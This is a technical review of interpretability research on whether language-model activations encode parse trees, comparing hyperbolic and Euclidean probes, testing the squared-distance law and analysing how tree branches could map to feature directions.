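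*Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) includes this comparison for three language models trained on DNA. The embeddings from HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 were significantly more hyperbolic than Gaussian points of the same dimension, while those from NT-500M were less hyperbolic. These results may not carry over to models of human language, but they show that comparing embeddings with flat data can change the conclusion.

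*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest survey of hidden states, measured δ at every layer of ten Llama and Qwen models. It reported that distances were far from tree-like in the middle layers and usually closer to tree-like in the final ones. Its score is δ divided by the largest distance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median score is about 0.995 in the middle layers and between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer.

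These values are impossible under that definition. For Euclidean distances, Ptolemy's inequality limits the score to 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which the corners of a square reach. For any distances that obey the triangle inequality, the limit is 0.5. Doubling the score, as some researchers do, would raise the Euclidean limit only to 0.59. The calculation must differ from the stated formula, so the pattern across layers cannot yet be used as evidence about curvature.

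In *HELM*, He, Anand and colleagues (2025) instead estimated a local quantity, the Ricci curvature around token embeddings from several language models, and found it was negative for the vast majority of tokens. On a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, this curvature tends to be negative where neighbours are not linked to one another. Random points in a high-dimensional flat space can also produce such a graph, and He and colleagues don't compare their results with a graph of random points.

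*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tests whether the embeddings around a token form a smooth surface with low curvature. Where the test rejects this hypothesis, the neighbourhood is either highly curved or not a smooth surface at all. In the second case, no single curvature describes it. A rejection is therefore not evidence for hyperbolic space in particular.

### Separating curvature from nonlinearity

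Two studies of vision-language models, which place images and captions in a shared space, use better tests. Some of these models apply an exponential map to an ordinary network's output, which makes their final space hyperbolic by design. Curvature has little effect near the origin, so Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, measured how far from the origin the embeddings lie in seven released models, relative to the scale set by the curvature. At those distances, the curved space stretches lengths by at most 2.2% compared with flat space.

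Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, trained four such models and found that distances before and after the exponential map were nearly the same. Deleting the map from the trained models changed average classification accuracy by less than 0.1 points. They then retrained each model in flat space with the same losses and data, and the flat versions did about equally well, so these models don't need the curvature.

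Chen and colleagues' syntax probe, by contrast, probably does use the curved part of the ball. If it fits the depths, a word four edges below the root lies at radius 2, where a circle is 1.8 times as long as in flat space. An informative test would therefore be to delete the probe's exponential map, compute flat distances with the trained matrix QP and rebuild the trees. If UUAS stayed near 83.7, the curvature would have helped only in finding the matrix, as the RBF kernel did. If UUAS fell, the trained probe would depend on the hyperbolic formula, but some flat nonlinear formula might still work just as well.

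A second test would extend the range of curvatures past 0 to positive values, where the probe's points lie on a sphere. The exponential map is nonlinear on a sphere too, but a circle of a given radius is shorter there than in flat space, which leaves less room for a tree's branches. If spherical probes improved on flat ones as much as hyperbolic probes do, nonlinearity would be the likely explanation. If scores rose only for negative curvatures, that would be evidence that negative curvature helps.

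The number of dimensions also matters. Flat space with 64 dimensions can embed nearly every sentence exactly, so hyperbolic space can improve on it only slightly. The theory predicts a clear hyperbolic advantage in two to five dimensions, when distance is unsquared and a scale factor lets the edges grow long. A fair test in that setting would compare the hyperbolic probe with a flat nonlinear probe that has the same number of dimensions and parameters, is trained in the same way and is checked on the same uninformative baselines. Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment comes closest to this test, but its flat probe is linear and its hyperbolic distance is squared.

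Even a clear win for the hyperbolic probe in that test would show only that hyperbolic distance suits the trees we can read from BERT. The activations are lists of numbers, and the probe supplies the rule for measuring distance between them. Showing that the network's own representations are curved would require evidence that its computations depend on hyperbolic distance.

Deleting a subspace can show that a network uses it, but not which geometry the network uses. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fitted flat linear probes for tree distance and depth to Qwen models. On school mathematics problems, deleting the distance probe's subspace lowered a 14-billion-parameter chat model's accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a random subspace of the same size. A hyperbolic probe with the same matrix would pick out the same subspace, so deleting it would have the same effect.

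A more specific intervention would move a word's activation between two positions, once along the shortest hyperbolic path and once along a straight line, and check which path changes the model's predictions as the tree implies. Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of path in vision-language models and found that they behaved similarly, as expected in a nearly flat region. The paths would differ much more in a syntax probe, so the comparison could distinguish the two geometries there.

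## How closely do trained networks follow the squared-distance law?

Trained networks follow the squared-distance law only loosely. Probes order distances correctly often enough to rebuild most of a parse tree, but many individual distances are wrong by half an edge or more. The usual scores depend only on the order of distances, so they cannot show that squaring the distance fits better than raising it to another power.

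### Edge lengths in BERT

Under the exact law, every edge of a parse has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues checked this on Penn Treebank sentences. They took word vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large, applied Hewitt and Manning's matrix B, and averaged the squared edge length for each grammatical relation. The averages ranged from about 1.2 to 2.5. The shortest edges included those joining a verb to its particle ("give" and "up") and a verb to the verb of an adverbial clause. The longest included those inside fixed expressions such as "as well as" and those joining a passive verb to its auxiliary. Prepositions were also unexpectedly close to the words they relate to.

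Coenen and colleagues also plotted one sentence in the two dimensions along which its points vary most. They compared the plot with an exact Pythagorean embedding of the same tree, a random branch embedding and a completely random arrangement, and saw a clear resemblance to the first two.

This likeness is weak evidence. The sentence was "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", and its parse is a single chain that matches the word order except in the last three words: "the", "field", "has", "reserves", "of", "barrels", "million", "21". Vectors that changed gradually from each word to the next, without encoding any syntax, would produce much the same plot. The plot also leaves out five of the exact embedding's seven dimensions, and those five hold 21% of its variance.

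### Noise or unequal edges?

Differences in edge length as large as those between 1.2 and 2.5 must be systematic, because random error would be much smaller. In a random branch embedding with 64 dimensions, the squared length of a single edge has a standard deviation of 0.18, so an average over 300 edges should fall within about 0.02 of 1.

One explanation is that the tree is weighted, since the law can still hold exactly if each relation has its own edge length. Coenen and colleagues lean toward this explanation, suggesting that BERT's syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks.

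But all the averages are above 1, which suggests that something else is also going on. Suppose each word's mapped vector has a random part of its own, unrelated to the tree, with an expected squared length of η/2. Two words' random parts then add η to the squared distance between them, so words m edges apart have an expected squared distance of

m + η

This makes every edge too long. The lengths would also differ between relations if some kinds of word had larger random parts.

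Measuring two-edge paths could distinguish these explanations. In a weighted tree, edge lengths add up, so if the edge from "the" to "dog" is 1.5 and the edge from "dog" to "chased" is 1.3, then "the" and "chased" are 2.8 apart. With word-level noise, the two-edge distance is smaller than the sum by η, because the random part of "dog" lengthens both edges but does not affect the distance between the outer words. Coenen and colleagues report averages over single edges, which fit both explanations.

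### Word order and nearby nouns

Hewitt and Manning's best probe missed more than one edge in six, and each missed edge implies a large error in distance. If the minimum spanning tree leaves out a true edge, it must contain a link between two words whose true path runs through that edge. The predicted distance for this link is no larger than the prediction for the missing edge. Under the law, however, the linked words are at least 2 apart and the edge has length 1. The errors in the two predictions therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least half an edge.

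Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for the causes of such errors in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They trained probes on layer 16 of each model, using English web text, and then tested them on natural sentences and on 80,000 generated ones. The generated sentences used three constructions, each with up to three levels of nesting:

- a prepositional phrase, as in "The mouse by the cat moves"
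- a clause in the middle, as in "The mouse that the cat chases moves"
- a clause at the end, as in "The cat believes that the mouse moves"

Another test used sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", in which adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun. The subject and verb are one edge apart however many adverbs come between them, so under the law the adverbs should make no difference. But a distance of just three words lowered the probe's accuracy on the subject–verb edge by about 40 percentage points.

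Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. In natural sentences, the probe did no better than distances between the raw activations, without a linear map, for edges whose head was ten levels below the root. The raw activations also matched the probe on the innermost subject and verb of sentences with a clause in the middle. Those two words are always adjacent, so linking them correctly is weak evidence that the activations encode syntax. The predictability of the words had little effect on accuracy.

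Nouns near the verb caused another kind of error. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "cat" is two edges from "moves", but the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns. Incorrect parses outnumbered correct ones even with a single prepositional phrase. The errors were more common when the two nouns agreed in number, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. They were somewhat less common with BERT-large, which uses the context on both sides of each word.

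The probe, rather than the network, may cause some of these failures. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most edges in the training sentences join neighbouring words, which biases the fitted map towards short edges. Even so, the probes recovered far more edges overall than raw activations or word distance did.

Vigneaux and colleagues examined how the distance between words affects the recovery of different grammatical relations. They fitted 64-dimensional probes to five models on the Penn Treebank, and the best UUAS ranged from 76.2 for ModernBERT to 81.5 for BERT-base. For each of 42 relations, they measured the share of edges recovered and tried to predict it from three quantities: the average logarithm of the distance in words, the spread of that logarithm, and the diversity of the head words. In BERT-base, these explained 74% of the variation between relations. Other things equal,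 doubling the typical distance between the two words lowers the share recovered by about 17 points. Relations with more varied heads also do worse, which suggests that the geometry depends on the particular words as well as the abstract relation.

Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the relations the probes recovered best, and adverbial clauses were among the worst. Coenen and colleagues, who used a different model, BERT-large, found that fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries had some of the longest edges and adverbial clauses some of the shortest. Both results can hold because the spanning tree depends only on comparisons between distances.

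Vigneaux and colleagues also ran the probe on a model trained on sentences with shuffled words. The best UUAS was 9.3, so the probe cannot produce the trees by itself.

### Pairs of words at the same tree distance

If two pairs of words are equally far apart in the tree, the law requires the same squared distance for both. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested this with 1,000 sets of three questions, such as:

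- "What did she see him eat?"
- "What did she expect him to eat?"
- "What did she think he ate?"

In all three, the second subject ("him" or "he") is one edge from its verb and two from "what". Chen and Chin trained a probe for every layer of 13 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and compared the distances.

Compared with "see him eat", the distance between the second subject and its verb was larger in "expect him to eat" and smaller in "think he ate", typically by 0.1 to 0.3. All 13 models showed both effects at most layers. The extra word "to" might explain the increase, but word distance cannot explain the decrease, because the subject and verb are next to each other in both "him eat" and "he ate". The choice of main verb does not account for the pattern either, since the distance was still 0.19 to 0.39 larger in "expect him to eat" than in "expect he ate".

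By contrast, the distance from "what" to the second subject was largest in the "think he ate" questions. Chen and Chin then kept the words of each question the same and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb, for example replacing the vector for "expect" with one for "think". In 8 of the 13 models, the two distances moved in opposite directions whichever verb they replaced, as expected from the comparison between natural questions.

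Chen and Chin's explanation comes from Minimalist syntax, a theory in which the grammar completes a sentence in units called phases. They propose that a network represents words in the same phase as closer together. Phase theory doesn't imply this, and they present it as one possible account. The account also requires that the shared phase in "think he ate" reduce the distance between the subject and verb more than a smaller phase boundary between them increases it.

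A weighted tree with one length per relation cannot reproduce these differences, whether or not phases cause them, because the edge has the same label, subject, in the intended parse of all three questions. The edge's length would have to depend on the surrounding clause as well as the relation.

The baseline has a larger discrepancy. In the "see him eat" questions, probe distances were around 2 to 3 for pairs only one or two edges apart. The probes were trained on web text, so some of the discrepancy may come from applying them to short, unusual questions.

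### A grammar whose trees are known

Linguists also disagree about the correct tree for natural sentences. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) avoided this problem in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* by training a language model on text from an artificial grammar. The grammar splits a document into segments, the segments into sentences, and the sentences into subjects, verbs and objects. The model received only the resulting tokens, with no labelled parses. A structural probe later recovered about 90% of the tree's edges from layers 5 to 10, so predicting tokens can be enough to produce tree-like distances.

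These distances appeared late in training. By about 4,000 steps, the model had learned the grammar's local rules for which tokens could come next, but the probe's accuracy in recovering the trees rose sharply only later. Rohweder and colleagues measured this accuracy with UUAS, so their result does not test the values of the distances.

### H-probes and trees outside syntax

Dawes and colleagues used their H-probes to look for trees in reasoning instead of grammar. They gave six Qwen models a drawing of a binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and one or two levels below the root. The models had to write out the shortest path from one node to another, or through three chosen nodes in turn. The researchers then used the probes to compare the activations at the node numbers in the answer.

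Dawes and colleagues first reduced the activations to their ten main components, which held about 90% of the variance in most layers. They then mapped these linearly to between two and five dimensions, fitting plain distance rather than squared distance to tree distance. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out examples at each model's best layer.

| Model | Fully correct answers (%) | Error in 2 dimensions | Error in 5 dimensions |
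|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 1.5B | 22.7 | 1.30 | 1.23 |
| Reasoning, 7B | 70.5 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Reasoning, 14B | 88.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Chat, 1.8B | 2.5 | 1.37 | 1.30 |
| Chat, 7B | 7.1 | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Chat, 14B | 17.9 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

Plain distance cannot match tree distance exactly on the seven-node trees, because each child of the root has three neighbours, which poses the same problem as a verb with three dependents. But the unavoidable mean squared error over all 21 pairs of nodes is at most 0.015. An arrangement with this error has the root at the origin, its children 1.08 away in opposite directions along an axis, and the four leaves 1.85 along the axis and 0.9 to either side, with the two pairs of leaves in perpendicular planes. The best probe's error was 0.40, so almost all of it must have come from something other than the choice of plain distance.

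The probes' data also contained few forks. The probes compared only nodes within the same answer, and the shortest path between two nodes is a chain, which plain distance fits exactly. Of the 252 possible routes through three chosen nodes of a seven-node tree, only 48 visit a node together with all three of its neighbours, which corresponds to about 90 of the 1,000 examples. The success of plain distance in this experiment is therefore not evidence against the squared law, because the two predictions rarely differ by more than the probe's error.

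A probe may succeed even if the network doesn't represent the tree. Along a shortest path, the tree distance between two nodes equals the difference between their positions in the written answer, so a probe that read only a token's position would do well on every such path. It would also do better on correct answers than on incorrect ones, and about as well in two dimensions as in five, as Dawes and colleagues observed. Their control, which shuffles the nodes of the true tree, doesn't rule out this explanation, because shuffling also breaks the match between tree distance and position.

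Position in the answer could also explain the results on larger trees. On trees with three or four levels below the root, distances still correlated strongly with the true distances when the 14B reasoning model answered correctly, although the errors were larger. For depth, the correlation was only 0.2 to 0.3. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the model can work out distance from local relations, while depth needs a stable reference to the root. But a signal for position in the answer would also transfer for distance and not for depth. Routes that double back can distinguish the two explanations, because the model writes the same node at two positions. Dawes and colleagues show several such routes where the projected points resemble the tree, but they chose these examples for their quality.

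They also deleted the subspace the probes found, which had five dimensions for distance and one for depth. At layer 31 of the 14B reasoning model, this lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the six main components of the activations over the whole chain of reasoning, but less than deleting the six main components of the node tokens. The model evidently uses information in this subspace, but the deletion cannot show whether that information is tree distance or position.

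The results were weaker on less artificial tasks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, another language model judged which steps of a solution depended on which. The best correlation with distance in the resulting graph was 0.29 for the reasoning model and 0.26 for the chat model. Deleting the distance subspace lowered the reasoning model's accuracy by 5.5 points, while deleting a random subspace lowered it by 2.7. This gap was much smaller than in the chat model. These graphs often aren't trees, because a step can depend on several earlier ones.

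On two tasks from HiBench, a benchmark of questions about hierarchies, the correlation was 0.91 for depth but 0.37 for distance. For questions about common ancestors, 52% of the originally correct answers stayed correct after the probe's subspace was deleted, compared with 73% after a random one was deleted. However, enough wrong answers became right that overall accuracy did not change.

### Encoders trained to match the tree

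In *Dependency parsing with structure preserving embeddings*, Kádár, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained a network to place words at the right distances, rather than probing its existing vectors. Their parser uses a recurrent encoder to map each word in a sentence to a point. A word's head should be the word at distance 1 that is one level closer to the root. They tried squared Euclidean distance and L1 distance, with enough dimensions for either to match the tree distances exactly.

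The table shows their results on English web text for four training losses. The first penalises only errors in distance, as Hewitt and Manning's probe does, and the others reward choosing the right head.

| Training loss | Correct heads, squared (%) | Correct heads, L1 (%) | Rank correlation, squared | Rank correlation, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in distance | 90.28 | 90.53 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
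| Likelihood of the true head | 91.47 | 91.51 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Margin over other heads | 91.43 | 91.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Match to the head probabilities of an exact embedding | 86.82 | 91.79 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

When the loss concerned only distance, L1 and squared Euclidean distance did about equally well. With the other losses, L1 was slightly or clearly better. Kádár and colleagues point out that L1 has more exact solutions. In m dimensions, it can fit any tree with up to 2m leaves. Squared distance is therefore not particularly necessary when an encoder is free to arrange its points.

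The second row shows that accurate parsing doesn't need accurate distances either. With that loss, the parser found about 91.5% of heads under both metrics. But Xiao and Fancellu report in *Towards explainable representations for natural language understanding* that the parser's median predicted distance between words joined by an edge was about 10, while the true distance is 1. Adding the distance loss corrected much of this error without lowering accuracy. For L1, the rank correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and the share of correct heads from 91.51% to 91.77%. The best model's distances were close to the true ones up to about five edges.

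### What a test of the exponent would need

The measurements support an approximate ordering of distances, partly distorted by word order, more than they support the squared-distance law. The values researchers have examined, in BERT's edge lengths and in Chen and Chin's questions, are far from the whole numbers the law requires. Hewitt and Manning's better results with squared distances could be due to easier training.

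UUAS can stay almost the same after a change that would break the squared-distance law. Layer normalisation divides each word's vector by its own spread, so even if a linear map gave exact tree distances before this step, generally no linear map would do so afterwards. Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2's vectors with and without layer normalisation, and the best UUAS was almost the same, at 77.4 and 77.6.

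A direct test would have to compare how distance grows along a path. If one edge has length 1, each power p predicts the following:

| Power p | Distance over 2 edges | Distance over 4 edges | Angle at the middle word of a 2-edge path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 180° |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 2.52 | 105° |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 90° |
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 78° |

Reading these values from an existing probe would be circular, because that probe was trained to fit the squared-distance law. Each power needs its own probe, with the same number of dimensions and several starting points, including the matrix from the squared probe. Comparing the probes' errors on new sentences, measured in edges, would show whether the square fits better or is merely easier to train.

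The comparison also has to allow for word-level noise. If the squared law holds but noise adds 1 to every squared distance, words one edge apart are at distance √2 and words four edges apart are at distance √5. The ratio is 1.58, almost exactly the ratio for p = 3 without noise. Each probe therefore needs a constant offset as well as a scale factor.

The choice of trees matters just as much. A chain has an exact embedding at every power from 1 upwards, and plain distance can fit a node with three neighbours to within about a tenth of an edge. Telling the powers apart requires trees with wide forks and many levels, which ordinary sentences rarely have. An artificial grammar like Rohweder and colleagues' could generate such trees. It could also vary word order independently of the tree, so that a probe could not succeed by measuring how far apart the words are in the text.

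## Does an exact tree embedding give every branch its own independent direction?

An exact Pythagorean embedding gives every branch in a sentence's tree its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Each word's point is therefore a sum of separate on-off features, one for each edge between the word and the root. But the right angles appear only after the probe's linear map, and the directions can differ from one sentence to the next. A hyperbolic embedding can fit a large tree in two dimensions, where no three branches can have independent directions.

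### The ancestor code

With the root at zero, the inner product of a word's vector with a branch vector is 1 if the branch lies on the path from the root to the word, and 0 otherwise. We can therefore write each word as a string of these bits, one per branch. The table gives this ancestor code for "the dog chased a cat", with the branches in the order chased–dog, dog–the, chased–cat, cat–a.

| Word | Code with root "chased" | Active features | Code with root "dog" | Active features |
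|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0000 | 0 | 1000 | 1 |
| dog | 1000 | 1 | 0000 | 0 |
| the | 1100 | 2 | 0100 | 1 |
| cat | 0010 | 1 | 1010 | 2 |
| a | 0011 | 2 | 1011 | 3 |

The number of active features equals the word's depth. In a bushy tree, the code is very sparse. For example, in a complete binary tree with 19 levels below the root, each node has at most 19 of 1,048,574 features active. In a chain rooted at one end, half the features are active on average.

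A sparse autoencoder assumes this form. Although the features have independent directions, they do not activate independently, because with "chased" as the root, dog–the can be active only when chased–dog is.

The code also depends on the root, although the distances do not. Moving the root from "chased" to "dog" reverses the branch between them, so its vector changes sign. The feature for that branch was active for "dog" and "the", and is now active for the other three words. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive weights, so they would represent the two versions as different features. They also usually subtract one fixed offset from every activation, which puts the root at zero in every sentence only if all root words map to the same point. The distance loss does not require this.

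A preference for sparse codes would pick out a root, but not always the grammatical one. The five words have 6 active features in total when "chased" is the root, 7 when "dog" is, and 10 when "the" is. In "I think the dog chased a cat", the grammatical root is "think", which gives a total of 12. Moving the root to "chased" lowers the total to 9, because five of the seven words are on the "chased" side of the edge between the two verbs.

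### Right angles that depend on the map

A structural probe measures distances after applying its matrix B. Hewitt and Manning point out that this amounts to choosing a new inner product for the original activations. Under the ordinary inner product, the branches can meet at almost any angle.

Suppose two branches in the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), less than 6 degrees apart. The matrix with rows (1, −10) and (0, 10) sends them to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. We can still read each branch separately from the original activations, but not by taking the dot product with the branch itself. To read the first branch, we use the vector (1, −10), whose dot product is 1 with the first branch and 0 with the second. Its length is about 10, so it magnifies noise in the activations about tenfold.

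Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split the probe's linear map into a rotation followed by a stretch along each axis. A linear map can also end with a second rotation, but that does not change distances. On BERT-large, the rank correlation with tree distance was 0.842 with both parts and 0.513 with the stretch alone. The tree's directions therefore do not align with the network's individual coordinates.

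A more serious problem is that some linear map will fit almost any tree to a single sentence. A linear map can send linearly independent vectors to any targets, and twenty word vectors in 1,024 dimensions are almost always linearly independent. Some B therefore sends them to the exact embedding of the correct parse, and another B sends them to that of a chain. Since such a B exists for each of the roughly 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees on 20 words, a perfect fit to one sentence is no evidence about the network.

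A few dozen sentences are not enough either. Only differences between word vectors affect the distances, and a 20-word sentence has 19 independent differences. Together, 53 such sentences have 1,007, which can all be linearly independent because the word vectors have 1,024 dimensions. If they are, one B can fit every sentence to an arbitrary tree. Limiting the probe to 64 output dimensions does not prevent this, because all the sentences can use the same 19.

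Memorisation has to fail with many more sentences. The loss depends on B only through BᵀB, which has 524,800 free entries when the activations have 1,024 dimensions. Each 20-word sentence imposes 190 equations, one per pair of words, so an exact fit to randomly chosen trees should be impossible beyond about 2,760 sentences.

Limisiewicz and Mareček tested this by assigning randomly generated trees to the more than 16,000 sentences of an English web corpus. The probe could barely fit the random trees even on its training sentences, where the best correlation for distance was 0.242. For real parses, the correlation was 0.843 on sentences the probe had never seen. Limisiewicz and Mareček suspect that the 0.242 comes from properties all trees share, such as two words joined to the same third word being 2 apart. The success on real parses must therefore come mainly from the activations.

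### Why one direction per relation fails

Fitting one map to many sentences does not force their branches to share directions, because the loss never compares words from different sentences. A network could use new random branch vectors for each sentence. The distances would be nearly right, but dictionary learning would have no recurring directions to find. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, raise the same concern about a related mechanism in which similar ID vectors mark words as linked. The IDs could be effectively random in each text, as long as different ones are far apart, so dictionary learning might find no useful signal.

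The natural way to make directions recur is to give each grammatical relation its own. The two articles in "the dog chased a cat" have already shown one problem, since their shared direction cancels and puts them too close together. Two other cases are worse:

- In "the big brown dog", both adjectives modify "dog". They land on the same point, at distance 0 from each other, although the tree requires 2.
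- In "my friend's neighbour's dog", "neighbour" is the possessor of "dog" and "friend" is the possessor of "neighbour". The two steps point the same way, so the squared distance from "dog" to "friend" is 4, although the tree again requires 2.

In general, suppose the path between two words climbs uᵣ edges of relation r and descends dᵣ of them. With one perpendicular unit direction per relation, the squared distance is

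Σᵣ (uᵣ − dᵣ)²

but the tree distance is Σᵣ (uᵣ + dᵣ). The two agree if no relation occurs twice on the path, and otherwise only by coincidence, as when the path climbs three edges of one relation and descends one. Any two edges of a tree lie on some common path, so an exact embedding of this kind requires every edge in the sentence to have a different relation. Few long sentences meet this condition. In the 150,000 edges on which Coenen and colleagues tested a relation classifier, three relations (prepositions, their objects and determiners) made up a third of the total.

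In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained the Polar Probe, a single linear map, with two losses that conflict in this way. One is Hewitt and Manning's, which reaches zero only if all the edges in a sentence are perpendicular. The other pushes edges of the same relation to be collinear and edges of different relations to be perpendicular. No map can bring both losses to zero when a sentence repeats a relation.

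Yet the Polar Probe recovered about as many edges as an ordinary structural probe. A pair of edges with the same relation also had a higher cosine than a pair with different relations about 95% of the time, compared with 74% for the structural probe. These results are compatible if same-relation edges share only part of their direction. Suppose each branch vector combines a component for its relation with a component of its own, so that any two edges of the same relation have cosine c, apart from the sign. For a path of m edges, the squared distance is then

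(1 − c)m + c Σᵣ (uᵣ − dᵣ)²

For words that are not joined, m is at least 2, so this is at least 2(1 − c). If c is below ½, every such pair is farther apart than the two ends of an edge, and the minimum spanning tree is exactly right. At c = 0.4, the two adjectives would be 1.2 apart and the stacked possessives 2.8, rather than both 2. A relation can therefore have a recurring direction that is easy to find with a linear probe, even though each branch also needs a component that does not come from the relation.

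Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for such directions by training a dictionary on differences between word vectors instead of on the vectors themselves. In the ancestor code, the difference between two words that share an edge would have a single active feature. But a network may not use the same directions for every subject. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode hierarchies of locations and of persons in largely different subspaces, although the structure within them is similar.

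### Binding directions to words or positions

A network can repeat a relation without repeating a direction by combining the relation with something else that identifies the edge. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* gave a general method for this, called role–filler binding. A role is a place in a structure, such as "subject", and a filler is what occupies it, such as "dog". Each role and each filler has its own vector. The binding of filler f to role r is their tensor product f ⊗ r, a table of every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The sum of these bindings represents the structure. If the role vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, multiplying the sum by one role's vector gives that role's filler.

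The inner product of two bindings is the product of the separate inner products:

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

Two bindings are therefore perpendicular if their fillers or their roles are perpendicular. If we bind the adjective relation to "big" for one branch and to "brown" for the other, the branches are perpendicular as long as the two word vectors are, and the adjectives are 2 apart, as required.

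Binding to the word still gives two branches the same direction when both the word and the relation repeat, as with the two articles in "the dog chased the cat". Binding to the word's position in the sentence solves this, because every word except the root hangs from exactly one edge, so its position identifies that edge. The table compares the number of directions needed for 40 relations, a vocabulary of 50,000 words and sentences of up to 50 words.

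| One direction for each | Directions needed | Exact distances |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 40 | Only if no relation repeats |
| Relation and word | 2 million | Only if no word repeats in the same relation |
| Position | 50 | Always |
| Relation and position | 2,000 | Always |
| Relation, word and position | 100 million | Always |

The third row shows that a very small dictionary, reused in every sentence, can produce an exact geometry. Each feature means something like "this is word 7 or lies below word 7 in the tree". The features carry no grammatical content, so someone who inspected one across many sentences would see unrelated words. A transformer could plausibly build such a code. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a similar pointer mechanism, which adds a transformed copy of one word's position vector to another word, and cite a circuit that appears to work this way.

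Adding the relation makes the features more informative without requiring many more dimensions. Branches at different positions are already perpendicular, so the relation vectors can be close together, for example at different angles in a plane. All 2,000 directions then fit into 50 × 2 = 100 dimensions with every distance exact. Another linear map can sum the 50 position blocks, leaving only the relation. A probe could therefore find a common direction for "subject" even if the network stored a separate one for each position.

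Binding makes one concept appear many times in a dictionary. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies echo features. In one of their schemes, a parent's vector is M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its children's vectors and M₁ and M₂ are fixed random matrices. Each step up the tree multiplies a feature's direction by one of the matrices. A feature that can occur at any of the eight leaves of a tree three levels deep therefore has eight different directions at the root. Some combinations may also be too rare for a dictionary to learn.

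Zhang and McCoy built such a dictionary for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and 5 verbs. Giving each pairing of a word with a role its own direction takes 159 directions, compared with 82 words and 3 roles. Dictionaries built from fitted bindings explained 96% of the variance in the sentence vectors, on average over six models. So a list of features that look separate can come from a smaller set of words and roles. But every sentence had the same three roles, and they leave syntax trees to future work.

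### More directions than dimensions

A probe that maps into k dimensions can have at most k mutually perpendicular branches. Sixty-four dimensions are enough for an ordinary sentence, but not for a large dictionary of mutually perpendicular directions. Among any 2,000 unit vectors in 64 dimensions, some pair has a cosine of at least 0.12 in absolute value. If those two vectors were branches of the same tree, at least one squared distance would be wrong by 0.06 or more.

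Small overlaps add up when a word has several active features. Suppose the dictionary's directions are random and a word lies five edges below the root. The reading along an inactive direction should be 0, but the five active branches add an error with a standard deviation of √(5/k) in k dimensions, or 0.28 when k = 64. If we count a feature as active when its reading exceeds ½, we wrongly count about 4% of the inactive features, which is more than 70 in a dictionary of 2,000. In 1,024 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.07, and false detections almost disappear. A dictionary that works well on the full activations could therefore fail on a probe's output.

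The 2,000 directions bound to relations and positions avoid this interference in only 100 dimensions, because the ones that overlap share a position and so never occur together in a sentence. Interference therefore depends on which features occur together, as well as on the number of features and dimensions.

Probe distances can have a high rank correlation with tree distance even when branches overlap considerably. When Limisiewicz and Mareček penalised the number of dimensions their probe used, the best correlation was 0.835 with 76 dimensions, 0.784 with 21 and 0.746 with 14. Fourteen dimensions can hold an exact embedding of at most 15 words, but the score covers sentences of up to 50, so the branches of the longer sentences cannot all be orthogonal.

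### Hyperbolic steps do not add as vectors

Sarkar's construction fits a tree of any size into the hyperbolic plane, which has only two independent directions. All the branches share those two directions, even if there are a million of them, and a node's position is no longer a sum of steps.

Two people start at the same point. One walks 2 units east, turns left 90 degrees and walks 2 more. The other walks 2 units north, turns right 90 degrees and walks 2 more. On a flat plane, they end at the same point. In the hyperbolic plane with curvature −1, they end 5.3 units apart, although each walked only 4. A hyperbolic position therefore depends on the order of the steps, whereas a word's vector in the ancestor code is the same whatever order we add its branches in.

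A dictionary trained on Poincaré disk coordinates would also do badly at the deeper levels. With edges of length 5, the first step from the root covers 0.987 of the disk's radius, and a second step in the same direction covers only 0.013. Leaving out the second step would add about 1/5,500 as much squared error as leaving out the first, so learning it would barely reduce the training error, even though the two edges are equally long in the tree.

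A nonlinear map can recover nearly perpendicular branches from these positions, because hyperbolic distances equal squared Euclidean distances in a space with enough dimensions. No linear map can do this, because linear maps send a plane to a space of at most two dimensions. So whether branches have independent directions depends on the coordinates a network uses, and the tree distances do not determine those coordinates.

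### Separating subtrees by region

An embedding can make it easy to tell which subtree a point belongs to without giving each branch its own direction. In Sarkar's construction, the perpendicular bisector of an edge separates the child and all its descendants from the rest of the tree. The Lorentz model describes each point in the hyperbolic plane with three numbers, and a node belongs to the subtree if a weighted sum of its three numbers is positive, so the test is linear. The complete binary tree with 19 levels would have 1,048,574 such tests, all correct given enough numerical precision.

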